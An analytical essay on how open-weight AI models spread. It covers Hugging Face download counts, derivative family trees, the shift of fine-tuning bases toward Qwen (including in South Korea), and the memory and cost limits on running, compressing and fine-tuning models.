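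Some models may take off late. Lambert and Brand describe DeepSeek V3.2 as an underperformer, which it was on day 90. But their list of the most-downloaded models shows it with 16 million downloads on 23 May 2026, when it was less than 180 days old. That would mean more than 170,000 downloads a day after day 90, compared with about 7,000 a day before. A large product may have adopted it, or a few automated systems may have started requesting it constantly. The two figures may also count different things, but if they are comparable, most of the downloads came after the first three months.

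Attention seems to fade much faster than downloads. The website Greverse gives an average "engagement duration" of six weeks for Hugging Face. Greverse is a weak source and doesn't define the measure, but the figure roughly fits the burst of likes that popular models get in their first month.

### Models that stay for years

Hugging Face's mid-year report found no model released in 2026 among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 date from 2022. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, says the ranking covers downloads made in 2026. So the older models aren't ahead just because they have been available for years, although a model released in June had only a few weeks to accumulate downloads.

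The 2022 figure probably understates their age. Longpre and colleagues note that Hugging Face did not record when a model was created until 2022, so models such as BERT, a Google text model that has been on the Hub since 2019, may also appear under 2022.

Only one model is among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. According to 华尔街见闻, Kimi K3 had about 60 downloads for each like, whereas all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 300,000. In *Four weeks of open weights*, lvwerra (2026) tracked fifteen notable releases from mid-June to mid-July 2026 and counted 4.3 million downloads in total. In the 30 days to 9 July, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 255.4 million, about 60 times as many.

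The age of the most-downloaded models varies with their size. Lambert and Brand list the ten most-downloaded language models in each of seven size classes as of May 2026. Three of the ten in the largest class, above 250 billion parameters, came out in 2026, but none in the six smaller classes did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from July 2024, led its class with 152.4 million downloads, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023, was still ninth.

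People who run very large models may switch sooner, because the hardware is expensive and a better model justifies the effort of switching. But the top ten is also easier to enter in the largest size class, where the tenth-place model had only 3.8 million downloads, compared with 30.2 million among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### How much of this is habit?

Nearly all downloads of the most popular old models must be made by software. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gets 255.4 million downloads a month, or about 8.5 million a day. Hugging Face had 13 million registered users in 2025, so two in three of them would have to download the model every day to reach that number by hand.

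Automated downloads can still reflect real use, though. A search service may download the model whenever it starts a new machine, then process thousands of documents with it. Another program may have real users but rely on the model only because a programmer picked it from a tutorial in 2021 and nobody has reconsidered the choice. A test server, by contrast, may load the model only to check that nothing crashes, then delete it.

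Friedman found that two software libraries, Transformers and Sentence Transformers, accounted for 82% of downloads in the sample of 3,000 models. This shows how programs access the models, but not what the programs do with them.

The Hub's public totals don't separate these cases, so nobody outside the company can reliably estimate what share of downloads comes from habit. The drop of about 30% in many models' download rates in October 2026 gives a rough idea of the scale. If a software change caused it, nearly a third of those models' counted downloads were requests that could stop without anyone losing a model they used.

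Llama's cumulative downloads rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, or about 25 million a month, although Meta had released few new models in the previous year. Over the same months, no Llama model was among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter. Customers choosing a model afresh had mostly moved to other models, while installed software and people running small Llama models on their own machines kept downloading Llama. Some of those people surely still prefer it. Others would have to rewrite prompts, repeat their fine-tuning and retest everything to switch, which can keep a model in use for years after its developer stops maintaining it.

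## How do people build on a released model?

Some people stay with an old model because they have already fine-tuned it, and many of them upload the result to the Hub. Others may then adapt that version. Researchers can follow the links between these uploads to see how much people have built on a release, which models they started from and what changed along the way.

### Drawing the family tree

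The links between models come from the base_model label in a model's README. The Hugging Face Hub turns this label into a tag that gives the parent and usually the method, so a model fine-tuned from Qwen1.5-72B has the tag "base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen1.5-72B". To reconstruct a lineage, a researcher downloads the tags of every public model, links each parent to its children and follows the links. A model with children but no parent is the root of a tree. Merged models have several parents, so a family that includes them is not strictly a tree.

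If a publisher forgets the label on a model, the family tree loses that model and all its descendants, which then look like a separate family. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on all 1.86 million models then on the Hub and found that only 67% had a model card. The label goes in the card, so the other third could not have one. They also found that models in family trees almost always have a card, but that is probably in large part because a model needs one to get into a tree.

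A false label puts a model and everything built on it in the wrong family. Some false labels are presumably mistakes, but others may be attempts to get noticed, because the Hub shows a model's relatives on its page. Labels can also be incomplete. Someone who fine-tunes another person's fine-tune may name only the famous original model, which makes the family tree look flatter than it is.

For the 2,875 most popular models in their data, Longpre and colleagues had annotators read papers and code repositories to find each model's parent instead of relying on the labels. The annotators counted a model as derived only if it inherited another model's weights, not just its design or code. This gives better lineages, but it isn't feasible by hand for two million models.

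It can also be unclear what counts as a parent. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*, reports that the South Korean government dropped Naver Cloud from its programme for home-grown AI because Naver had used components of Alibaba's Qwen. According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, these were Qwen's vision and audio encoders, separate networks that convert images and sound into numbers the language model can process. Naver's defence was that its main language model was its own, and the government had not been clear beforehand about what contestants could reuse. The Hub has tags for fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges, but not for models that reuse only another model's encoders.

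### Wide trees with few generations

Laufer and colleagues illustrate a family tree with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM that had 146 derivatives across five generations. Of its 18 children, 13 were quantizations and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, so the other 128 derivatives all descend from those two.

Most fine-tunes on the Hub are only one recorded generation from their base. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, 40,922 chains from a grandparent to a grandchild, and 10,965 chains that run one generation further. Each model in this count has at most one parent, so about 21% of fine-tunes have a recorded grandparent and 6% have a recorded great-grandparent.

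The families are very wide, however. Laufer and colleagues counted 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same parent. Counting both models in each pair, the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings. That average comes mostly from a few very large families, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of children. A model with 500 children, for example, accounts for 124,750 pairs. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most children when all kinds are counted, not only fine-tunes.

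Laufer and colleagues also measured structural virality, the average number of links between two members of a tree. If everyone builds directly on one model, any two derivatives are two links apart, however many there are. If people keep building on each other's versions, the average rises. Most trees scored low, although some reached a depth of nearly 40 generations. We can't tell from the tags alone whether a chain that long came from many developers or from one person who uploaded a new version after every round of training.

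The ten largest trees grew along S-curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth may have slowed because people start new projects from newer models. Each tree covers only part of a company's range of models, because Laufer and colleagues follow the labels and treat each size of a model as its own base. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are therefore in different trees, even though one team released both.

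### Why siblings look more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues borrowed a question from biology and asked how strongly models resemble their relatives. They treated each model's metadata (its licence, languages, task and other tags) as its DNA. For each model they made a list of numbers, v, with one number for each common term. The number is the count of that term in the model's metadata multiplied by the inverse of the share of all models that use it, so rare terms weigh more. The similarity of two models is

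similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ × ‖v₂‖),

which is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if the models have no terms in common.

Members of one family were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors wouldn't produce this. If a parent has ten labels and each child changes one at random, each child still shares nine labels with the parent, but two siblings usually share only eight, because each has changed a different label. For siblings to be more alike, the children must tend to change in the same ways. Laufer and colleagues found the same broad pattern with other similarity measures and with the text of the model cards.

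They read this as a sign that something in the market or the community pushes derivatives in common directions. Software may explain part of it more simply, since many people fine-tune with the same few libraries, which fill in the same labels and sentences for all of them. Most of the sampled sibling pairs also come from the largest families, so the result may be weak evidence about the many small ones. Models with identical labels can also behave very differently, because the labels don't describe the weights or the outputs.

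### Fewer languages and shorter model cards

To find the direction of these changes, Laufer and colleagues counted how often labels changed each way between parent and child, for example from translation to text generation and the reverse. They then looked for the ranking of labels that most of the changes follow. A ranking fitted to the data will always account for at least half of the changes, so only a much higher share is evidence of a consistent direction. About 23% of children had a different task label from their parent, and 95% of these changes followed the ranking, which runs from basic tasks such as feature extraction, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that this order may follow the stages of training a model.

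Licence labels also shifted, mostly towards looser terms. A model can list several languages, so the measure for languages allows for partial change. If a parent lists English, French and German and the child lists English, German and Korean, they share two of the four languages listed between them, so the change is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Base models with large families tend to list many languages, while their fine-tuned children usually list one or a handful, most often English. Of the models that list any language, more than 75% include English and 4.4% include Chinese, the second most common.

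Laufer and colleagues think this reflects demand for English-language products. That may be so, but a language label often describes only the data that the publisher added. If someone fine-tunes a 100-language model on English conversations and labels it "English", it may still answer in Korean, perhaps a little worse than before. Longpre and colleagues told their annotators to list only the languages of the new training in such cases. The labels have therefore probably drifted more than what the models can do.

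Laufer and colleagues also conclude that documentation gets thinner as models pass from one developer to the next. A derivative's model card is about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter, and about 30% of derivatives have a card containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

It seems more likely that base models have unusually long cards. If the parent's card is twice as long as the child's and the gap is 5,000 characters, the child's card has about 5,000 characters, which is longer than the Hub average of 3,576. The models that thousands of people build on mostly come from companies with staff to describe them, and someone who publishes a fine-tune can leave readers to find the rest on the parent's page. The automatic text is more worrying, because it lists the software that ran and often includes little about what the new model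 is for.

### Which derivatives people download

Counting repositories gives an unpopular model the same weight as a popular one. Longpre and colleagues instead weighted the methods by downloads, using a sample that annotators had labelled by hand. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples with the right answers attached, accounted for 21% of downloads. Continued pretraining, which resumes the model's original kind of training, usually on a large amount of raw data from a new field or language, accounted for 16%. Quantization accounted for 4%. Models trained from scratch accounted for at most 59%, since less common methods made up part of the remainder.

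These figures are five-year averages, and the mix has changed. Quantization's share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, much of it from intermediaries that compress other developers' models. The share for adapters and similar lightweight methods rose from 0.7% in the period up to 2022 to 8.8% in 2025. The sample also covers only popular models, so it misses the many small adapters and compressed copies that have only a few downloads each.

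Longpre and colleagues attribute 7% of downloads to models two or more steps from their base. Their breakdown of second steps gives a higher total, with 7% for further pretraining, 5% for adapters and similar methods, and 4% for fine-tuning. The two may define a step differently. Either way, most downloads go to original models or to derivatives made directly from them, which fits the wide trees with few generations that Laufer and colleagues found.

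### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

The model that people prefer to build on has changed twice in three years. Lambert and Brand tracked what share of each month's new derivatives was built on each developer's models. Mistral's share peaked at 57% in December 2023, soon after it released Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Meta's rose from 25% in November 2023 to a peak of 44% in August 2024, after Llama 3 and 3.1. Qwen's rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Meta's share had fallen to 11%.

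Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became the main choice as a base as early as June 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account, since spam got through their filter that month and they also say that Meta led in the second half of that year. Qwen 2.5, released in September 2024, looks like a better starting point for Qwen's lead. From May 2025, Qwen's share never fell below about 40%.

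People also seem to keep building on a model family after it goes out of fashion. Llama and Google's Gemma each accounted for about 10% of new derivatives through early 2026, although their developers had released few models in the previous year. Someone who already has working training scripts and data for Llama can make another Llama derivative with little effort.

Qwen's 69% is its share of a fairly narrow group. Lambert and Brand count only labelled derivatives of the language models they track, and they leave out compressed copies. This excludes the image generator FLUX.1-dev and its huge family of derivatives. It apparently also excludes a fine-tune of someone's Qwen fine-tune, unless the first fine-tune is itself on the tracked list.

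The widest recent count is in Hugging Face's mid-year report for 2026, which lists 151,448 Qwen derivatives. According to the report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Google is second with 82,506, and Qwen has 2.6 times as many as Meta, which would give Meta about 58,000. In the first seven months of the year, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, about one in thirteen of the roughly 2,500 models added to the Hub daily.

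Hugging Face's total had risen by about 38,000 models from the 113,000 in its spring review. The daily rate adds up to between 38,000 and 45,000 models over seven months, so the two totals are consistent if the spring figure describes the Hub at about the start of the year.

The third-largest source of derivatives in the mid-year report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models. Many are copies of Qwen models. When someone fine-tunes one of these, the label names Unsloth as the parent, so a researcher who wants to credit Alibaba has to trace Unsloth's copy back to the original. If Hugging Face didn't do this, its Qwen total is too low.

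### The move to Qwen in South Korea

The same change is visible in Korea. Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, studied it in a report that the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea published in October 2026. Choi examined 7,939 generative language models, all derivatives of existing models, that 1,993 Korean accounts had published on the Hub (이, 2026, *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중*).

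Korean accounts published 1,845 of these models between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the base for 49.3% of them, American models for 35.9% and Korean models for 14.9%. In 2023, the Chinese share was 1.2% and the American share was 79.5%. The Chinese share rose to 7.2% in 2024 and 22.0% in 2025. Qwen was the base for 864 of the 2026 models, or 46.8%. Google's Gemma had 14.7%, Llama 13.8% and Exaone, from the Korean company LG, 9.3%.

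Korean developers seem to have switched to Chinese models later than developers elsewhere. In 2025 Chinese models were the base for 22% of new Korean derivatives, while Qwen alone was the base for at least 40% of new derivatives worldwide from May. The two shares were counted differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Choi attributes Qwen's success to its range of sizes, support for 119 languages and development tools, but counts of derivatives can't show which of these mattered.

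The Korean numbers are also small. Hugging Face's daily rate implies that people around the world add 864 Qwen derivatives every four or five days. The accounts in Choi's study published about four models each on average, so a few accounts uploading dozens of variants of one model could noticeably shift the national percentages.

### Descendants without users

The headline of Lee (2026), *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, presents Choi's result as a finding about services. Choi counted uploads to the Hub, and the rest of the study suggests that services look quite different. No Chinese service was among the ten most-used chatbot apps in South Korea in July 2026. Choi also searched the public code of 36 major Korean companies on GitHub and found no mention of a Chinese model. None of the 102 small and medium-sized companies in a survey reported using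 a Chinese AI service (李 and 唐, 2026, *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模*). However, 14 of 57 individual developers had public code that involved Chinese models.

Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen whom 李 and 唐 interviewed, sees no contradiction between the uploads and the survey. He thinks the uploads show what developers choose to work with, while the survey shows what companies formally buy and approve. An industry official whom Lee quotes similarly links Qwen's growth to lightweight experiments and everyday development work. If they are right, many of the 864 Qwen derivatives are trials that never reached a customer.

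The survey may also miss some real use. It asked about AI services, and a company that runs Qwen on its own computers may not count that as a service. The most common reason companies gave for avoiding Chinese AI was the risk of data leaks, at 80.2%, which is mainly a worry about sending data to someone else's servers. Moon reports that some Korean services with heavy traffic already rely mainly on Qwen and DeepSeek. If one of them fine-tuned a model and kept it private, Choi's count would not include it.

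DeepSeek has the opposite pattern, with many users but few derivatives. Its models handled up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025 and still had 31.1% in January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Yet only 19 of the 1,845 Korean models (1.0%) were built on DeepSeek's. Worldwide, Chinese models accounted for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 and Qwen alone for 69%, which leaves about one percentage point for DeepSeek and all other Chinese developers combined. People use DeepSeek's very large models through hosting companies and rarely fine-tune them.

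A count of derivatives is better evidence of how many people experimented with a model than of how many people use it. Most derivatives have no derivatives of their own, and more than half of public models on the Hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so most derivatives probably have few users. Spam and automated uploads by AI agents can also inflate the count. The count still helps in judging what a model might become, because a fine-tune shows that outsiders can change the model with the hardware and documentation available to them.

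### How a few developers shape a whole tree

A fine-tuned model starts with everything its base model learned, including its gaps and errors, and a short round of training on new data changes only some of it. The developer of the base model therefore decides for thousands of other people which languages the model handles well, what the training data leave out and which sizes are available. Qwen models are the base for 69% of the new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's count of language models, so one company makes these choices for most of them.

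Developers further down the tree can have similar influence. In the Granite family, two people or teams published the fine-tunes that 128 later models descend from, and any flaw or bias they introduced may have passed to those models. The makers of training libraries also shape the trees by deciding which labels and standard sentences appear on a new model's page.

The base developer loses most of its control over a model once it publishes it. Choi warns that Korean developers could suffer if a foreign company changed its licence terms or stopped releasing new versions, and an industry official cited by Lee adds the risk of sanctions. In each case, people would keep the weights they already have and existing derivatives would still work, though new licence terms or sanctions could restrict some commercial use. The greater loss would be access to future models, and developers who had built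 everything around one model family would have to switch to another.

When a base developer publishes a corrected model, every existing fine-tune keeps the old fault until somebody repeats the training, because each fine-tune is a separate copy of all the weights. By contrast, when the maintainers of a software library fix a bug, developers whose programs use the library can usually install the new version.

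## Do computing needs decide who can use a model?

To run or fine-tune a model, people need a computer that can hold its weights. Depending on the model, that could be a phone or several racks of data-centre chips. This is the most obvious reason some releases spread further than others, and one of the easiest to check, because the memory a model needs follows from its size.

### How much memory a model needs

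The weights take up

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8,

where dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes. A model with 27 billion parameters stored at 16 bits per weight, a common format for published models, needs 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 gigabytes (GB). The best graphics cards for home computers have around 24 to 32 GB, so it won't fit on one. At 4 bits it needs 13.5 GB and fits comfortably. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at 4 bits, which takes a server with several data-centre chips.

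Real files are usually a bit larger than the formula gives, because developers leave some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. lvwerra lists a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop when compressed to about one bit per weight. It takes 3.9 GB, compared with 3.4 GB by the formula. According to 华尔街见闻, compressed versions of Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has about 30 billion parameters, are under 20 GB. The formula gives 15 GB at 4 bits per weight.

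Besides its weights, a language model keeps intermediate results in memory for every token it processes, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Llama 3.1 8B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, or about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. A 10,000-token document therefore takes 1.3 GB. The model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens takes 17 GB, slightly more than the weights themselves. A server needs this space separately for each user it is answering at that moment.

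Memory also limits speed. To write one token, the computer has to read all the weights that the token uses. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second can read a 13.5 GB model about seven times a second, so it writes at most seven tokens a second, roughly as fast as a person reads. With the same model at 16 bits, it would write fewer than two tokens a second, if the model fit in its memory.

### Large models that use few of their weights

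Many of the largest releases are mixture-of-experts models, which need less computation for each token. An ordinary model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into separate blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, a small network scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and runs two, so it uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token.

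Newer models use an even smaller fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, a computer running Kimi K2 reads about 16 GB per token. A machine that reads 400 GB a second could generate up to 25 tokens a second, compared with less than one if it had to read all 500 GB of the model for each token.

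As with Kimi K3, the machine still has to hold every weight in memory, because the next token may need different experts and fetching them from disk would take too long. A mixture-of-experts design therefore reduces the computation needed for each word but not the memory. This suits a hosting company, whose thousands of customers keep the memory busy all day. Somebody running the model at home has to buy the same amount of memory and leave it idle most of the time. Lambert and Brand sort models by total parameters, which is the right choice for judging who can hold a model but overstates how much computation mixture-of-experts models need per word.

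### Which sizes people download

Most recorded downloads are of small models. According to Hugging Face's mid-year report for 2026, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. The pattern hasn't changed much recently, with models above 70 billion parameters taking only 3% of downloads in 2026. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* notes that the all-time figures cover only repositories that declare a parameter count. Many repositories don't, and Longpre and colleagues found the standard size field for only 23.6% of models and had to estimate the rest from file size.

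Lambert and Brand's figures look very different from Hugging Face's. Among the roughly 1,500 language models they track, those with 7 to 9 billion parameters have the most downloads, at 33.8%, followed by those with 1 to 5 billion. All models below 10 billion together have about 75%. Models under 1 billion can therefore have at most about a fifth of the total, compared with 83% in Hugging Face's data.

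The main reason is that the two counts cover different kinds of model. Lambert and Brand include only models that write text, while Hugging Face also counts models that search, classify, transcribe speech or recognise images, which are usually much smaller. Friedman broke down the 3,000 most-downloaded models of July 2026 by task. Text generation accounted for 17.6% of downloads, while three categories used mainly for search (sentence similarity, feature extraction and text ranking) together accounted for 28.4%. Only one of the ten most-downloaded models, Qwen3-0.6B, was a text generator.

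These figures are roughly consistent, though they cover different periods and samples. Lambert and Brand's size bands imply that at least 79% of text-generation downloads go to models with 1 billion parameters or more, which would be about 14% of Friedman's total. Hugging Face's figures imply 17% for all models of that size, and image and speech models could account for the difference.

Small models get more downloads partly because developers release so many of them. Comparing the most popular models in each size band reduces this effect. The medians below come from Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most-downloaded language models in each band on 23 May 2026.

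| Parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Median downloads of the top ten | Most downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Up to 0.5 GB | 19 million | Qwen3-0.6B, 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | 0.5–2.5 GB | 61 million | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, 207 million |
| 7–9 billion | 3.5–4.5 GB | 51 million | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 152 million |
| 10–50 billion | 5–25 GB | 22 million | gpt-oss-20b, 68 million |
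| 50–100 billion | 25–50 GB | 6 million | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 22 million |
| 100–250 billion | 50–125 GB | 5 million | gpt-oss-120b, 38 million |
| Over 250 billion | Over 125 GB | 10 million | DeepSeek-R1, 25 million |

Downloads fall steeply once a model no longer fits on an ordinary computer, but memory doesn't seem to be the only limit. Models with 1 to 5 billion parameters have about three times the median downloads of those under 1 billion, presumably because the smallest models write noticeably worse. Models above 250 billion parameters are also downloaded more than those between 50 and 250 billion, perhaps because a developer who has to rent a server anyway may as well run the best model available. The largest models' lead may be smaller than it looks, because some of their downloads are routine checks by servers that already hold the weights.

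Hugging Face's spring review reported that the typical leading model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times the downloads of one above 100 billion, a much smaller gap than 83% against 1%. In the table, the ratio is similar against the largest band (five or six times) and about twelve times against the 100 to 250 billion band.

Companies also choose which sizes to publish. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai release almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, so small versions of their main models aren't available to download. 华尔街见闻 reports that models above 70 billion account for nearly all of MiniMax's downloads in 2026, 88% of Moonshot's and 55% of DeepSeek's, but only 9% of Meta's and almost none of Google's. Alibaba's Qwen covers the full range and had about 2 billion downloads in the first seven months of the year, around 55 times as many as Moonshot. Six small Qwen3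 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from six other developers combined, including Mistral, NVIDIA and OpenAI.

### The average download and the typical one

Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of downloaded models, counting every download, rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

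A few very large models can produce this gap. If 97 of every 100 downloads are of models with 400 million parameters and the other three are of DeepSeek-R1, the mean is about 20.5 billion and the median is still 400 million. This may be close to what happened. DeepSeek-R1 and the equally large DeepSeek-V3 made up 3.8% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. That share would add about 25 billion to the mean, more than the whole 2025 figure. Longpre and colleagues estimate a lower share, 1.6%, for all mixture-of-experts models in 2025, which would still add around 11 billion. The mean was 1.76 billion in 2024, so nearly all of the rise came in the year DeepSeek-R1 appeared.

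Longpre and colleagues take the flat median as a sign that most people's computing resources have grown only modestly, while a few well-equipped users have moved to huge models. They seem right about the well-equipped users, but the median doesn't show that most people's resources have grown so little. A model with 406 million parameters takes up about 0.8 GB at 16 bits and would fit on a phone. Ordinary laptops could hold one ten times as large, so a shortage of memory can't be what keeps the typical download so small. More likely, the typical download does a job, such as search or classification, that has never needed billions of parameters.

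They also found that newly created models are larger on average than downloaded ones, and that the gap is growing. They suggest that most users may have to wait more than a year to run newly released models, although compression shortens the wait.

### Compressed copies

The simplest way around the memory limit is to use a smaller copy that someone else has made. Three intermediaries accounted for over 22% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, publishes compressed language models for LM Studio, a desktop program for running them. Another, comfy, repackages image and video generators for ComfyUI, a program popular with digital artists. The third, mlx-community, converts models to a format for Apple's own chips. Two other models in that year's top ten were 4-bit versions of small Llama and Qwen models built with MLC, a toolkit for running models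 on phones and in web browsers.

These groups have some power over which models spread. Most people with an ordinary computer will never compress a model themselves, so they can use a new release only if an intermediary compresses it well. A bad conversion can also make a good model look weak, so theCUBE Research advises companies to test compressed versions separately. It also advises developers to publish official compressed versions on the day of release.

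Developers vary widely in how much they depend on other people's copies of their models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), a machine-written analysis of the Hub's public counts, traced copies back to their base models. In September 2026, 70% of downloads of Mistral-based models came from other people's accounts, compared with 38% for Qwen and 8% for OpenAI. These copies include fine-tunes and adapters as well as compressed versions, so a high share can also mean that many people have adapted the model.

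OpenAI's share may be low because it published the weights of its gpt-oss models already compressed to about 4 bits, which left intermediaries little to shrink. At that compression, the 120-billion-parameter version takes up a little over 60 GB and fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. It has more than six times the downloads of the next model in its size band. OpenAI's name and the shortage of strong American alternatives must have helped, but the case at least fits the idea that people adopt a large model more readily when it is released in a size they can run.

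Demand for compressed copies is growing quickly. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of GGUF repositories rose by 464%, according to 华尔街见闻, while model repositories overall rose by 21.5%. Compressed Qwen models in this format had about 39.6 million downloads a month, nearly twice as many as Gemma's and more than five times as many as Llama's. Every GGUF file counts as a download, but automated tests on servers don't usually need this format, so much of this traffic probably comes from people who want to run a model themselves.

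Compression has limits, though. People have made GGUF versions of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 2 bits per parameter, it would need 700 GB, and a model loses a good deal of accuracy at so few bits. Enthusiasts can link several machines to hold it, but almost no one else can. Buying less hardware means accepting a weaker model. In Mozilla's comparison of scores on a general index of model ability, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

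### Running a model on someone else's computers

Hosted inference lets people use a model without having enough memory to run it themselves, because only the host has to load the weights. A model can therefore have many users but almost no recorded activity on the Hub.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash is the clearest example of a model whose heavy use through hosts barely shows in its downloads. It reached 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens. With 309 billion parameters, it would need about 155 GB of memory at 4 bits, far too much for a home computer. Hosts sometimes give a new model away for a few weeks, which can create bursts of use like this one, so a large share of tokens in one month doesn't prove that customers will stay.

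Hosted use has grown since then. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter on 3 August 2026, ending Google's 51-week lead and becoming the first open-weight developer to rank first. In the same month, eight of the ten models with the most tokens had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. But OpenRouter handles only part of the hosting market.

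For most users, using a hosted model is also much cheaper than running a large one themselves. 凤凰网 gives a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If a company needed eight rented chips at $2 an hour each to run a similar model itself, it would spend about $11,500 a month, enough to buy 2.6 billion output tokens at Z.ai's price. The company would have to generate about 1,000 tokens per second around the clock to match that price, not counting engineers' pay.

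Customers who rely on a host can't see or control the weights they are using, have to send it their data, and pay whatever it charges. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August 2026. With an open-weight model, customers can switch to another host of the same weights, or rent machines and run it themselves. That choice gives the release some value even to people who never download it.

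Hosted inference therefore lets anyone with a credit card use a large model, but people without the hardware still cannot hold the model themselves, inspect it or change it.

### Fine-tuning and running have different costs

Fine-tuning a model takes far more memory than running it. For every weight, the computer stores the weight, its gradient (a number that shows which way to adjust it), and two running averages of past gradients. Adam, the most common training method, uses these averages to set the size of each adjustment. At 32 bits each, the four numbers take 16 bytes. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 112 GB, compared with 14 GB to run it at 16 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it takes 432 GB. Storing some of these numbers at lower precision reduces the totals, but a full fine-tune still needs several times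 as much memory as ordinary use.

Adapters avoid most of this, because only the adapter needs gradients and averages. At 0.4% of the model's size, as in the earlier LoRA example, an adapter for the 27-billion-parameter model has 108 million numbers and needs about 1.7 GB during training. The frozen weights can stay at 4 bits, which takes 13.5 GB. The total is about 15 GB plus some working space, which fits on one good graphics card. The same calculation for a trillion-parameter model gives 564 GB, so an adapter doesn't help much if the base model is too large to fit in memory.

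Running a model takes less memory than fine-tuning it, but the computing continues for as long as anybody uses the model. Ten hours of fine-tuning on the same eight rented chips would cost $160, while keeping the result available on them would cost $11,500 a month. A hobbyist or student can easily afford to make a derivative but not to host it for others, which may be one reason the Hub has so many derivatives with almost no users.

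Companies with money or chips do most of the fine-tuning of large models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes American start-ups that fine-tune large Chinese mixture-of-experts models, as Cursor did for its coding model Composer. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many of the conversions. Making these versions took hardware that most developers don't have.

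The size of a base model limits who can build on it more than who can use it. DeepSeek's large models have many users but few derivatives. Qwen, which publishes models small enough to fine-tune on one graphics card, has by far the most derivatives. Qwen has other advantages too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of its lead comes from model size.

### Are small models popular because they are cheap?

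Download figures can't support Hugging Face's claim that small models still dominate real-world use, which the company made when announcing its mid-year report, according to a repost on traeai. The report includes a caveat, noted by The AI Wire, that activity on the Hub doesn't cover use through hosting companies or private deployments. Download counts also don't measure how much a model is used, since a server may download it once and answer a billion requests with it, as Friedman points out.

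Automated tests and pipelines certainly inflate download counts for small models, but it is much harder to say by how much. Longpre and colleagues' filtered data leave out repeated requests, and the median download is still a model with only 406 million parameters. Some automated traffic gets past the filters, but repeated tests alone are unlikely to explain why the typical downloaded model is so small.

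In the table of language models, those with 1 to 5 billion parameters have three times as many downloads as those below 1 billion. If tests were the main source of downloads, the smallest models would probably be far ahead, because testers want whatever loads fastest. Many of these downloads still come from software, but the pattern suggests that people or programs often pick a model large enough to be useful.

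Cost affects each kind of model differently. A search service could easily find the memory for a model much larger than all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has 22.7 million parameters. But an 8-billion-parameter model would do roughly 350 times as much arithmetic per token, and the service may have millions of documents to process. Small models are popular for this work because they are good enough and cost almost nothing per document.

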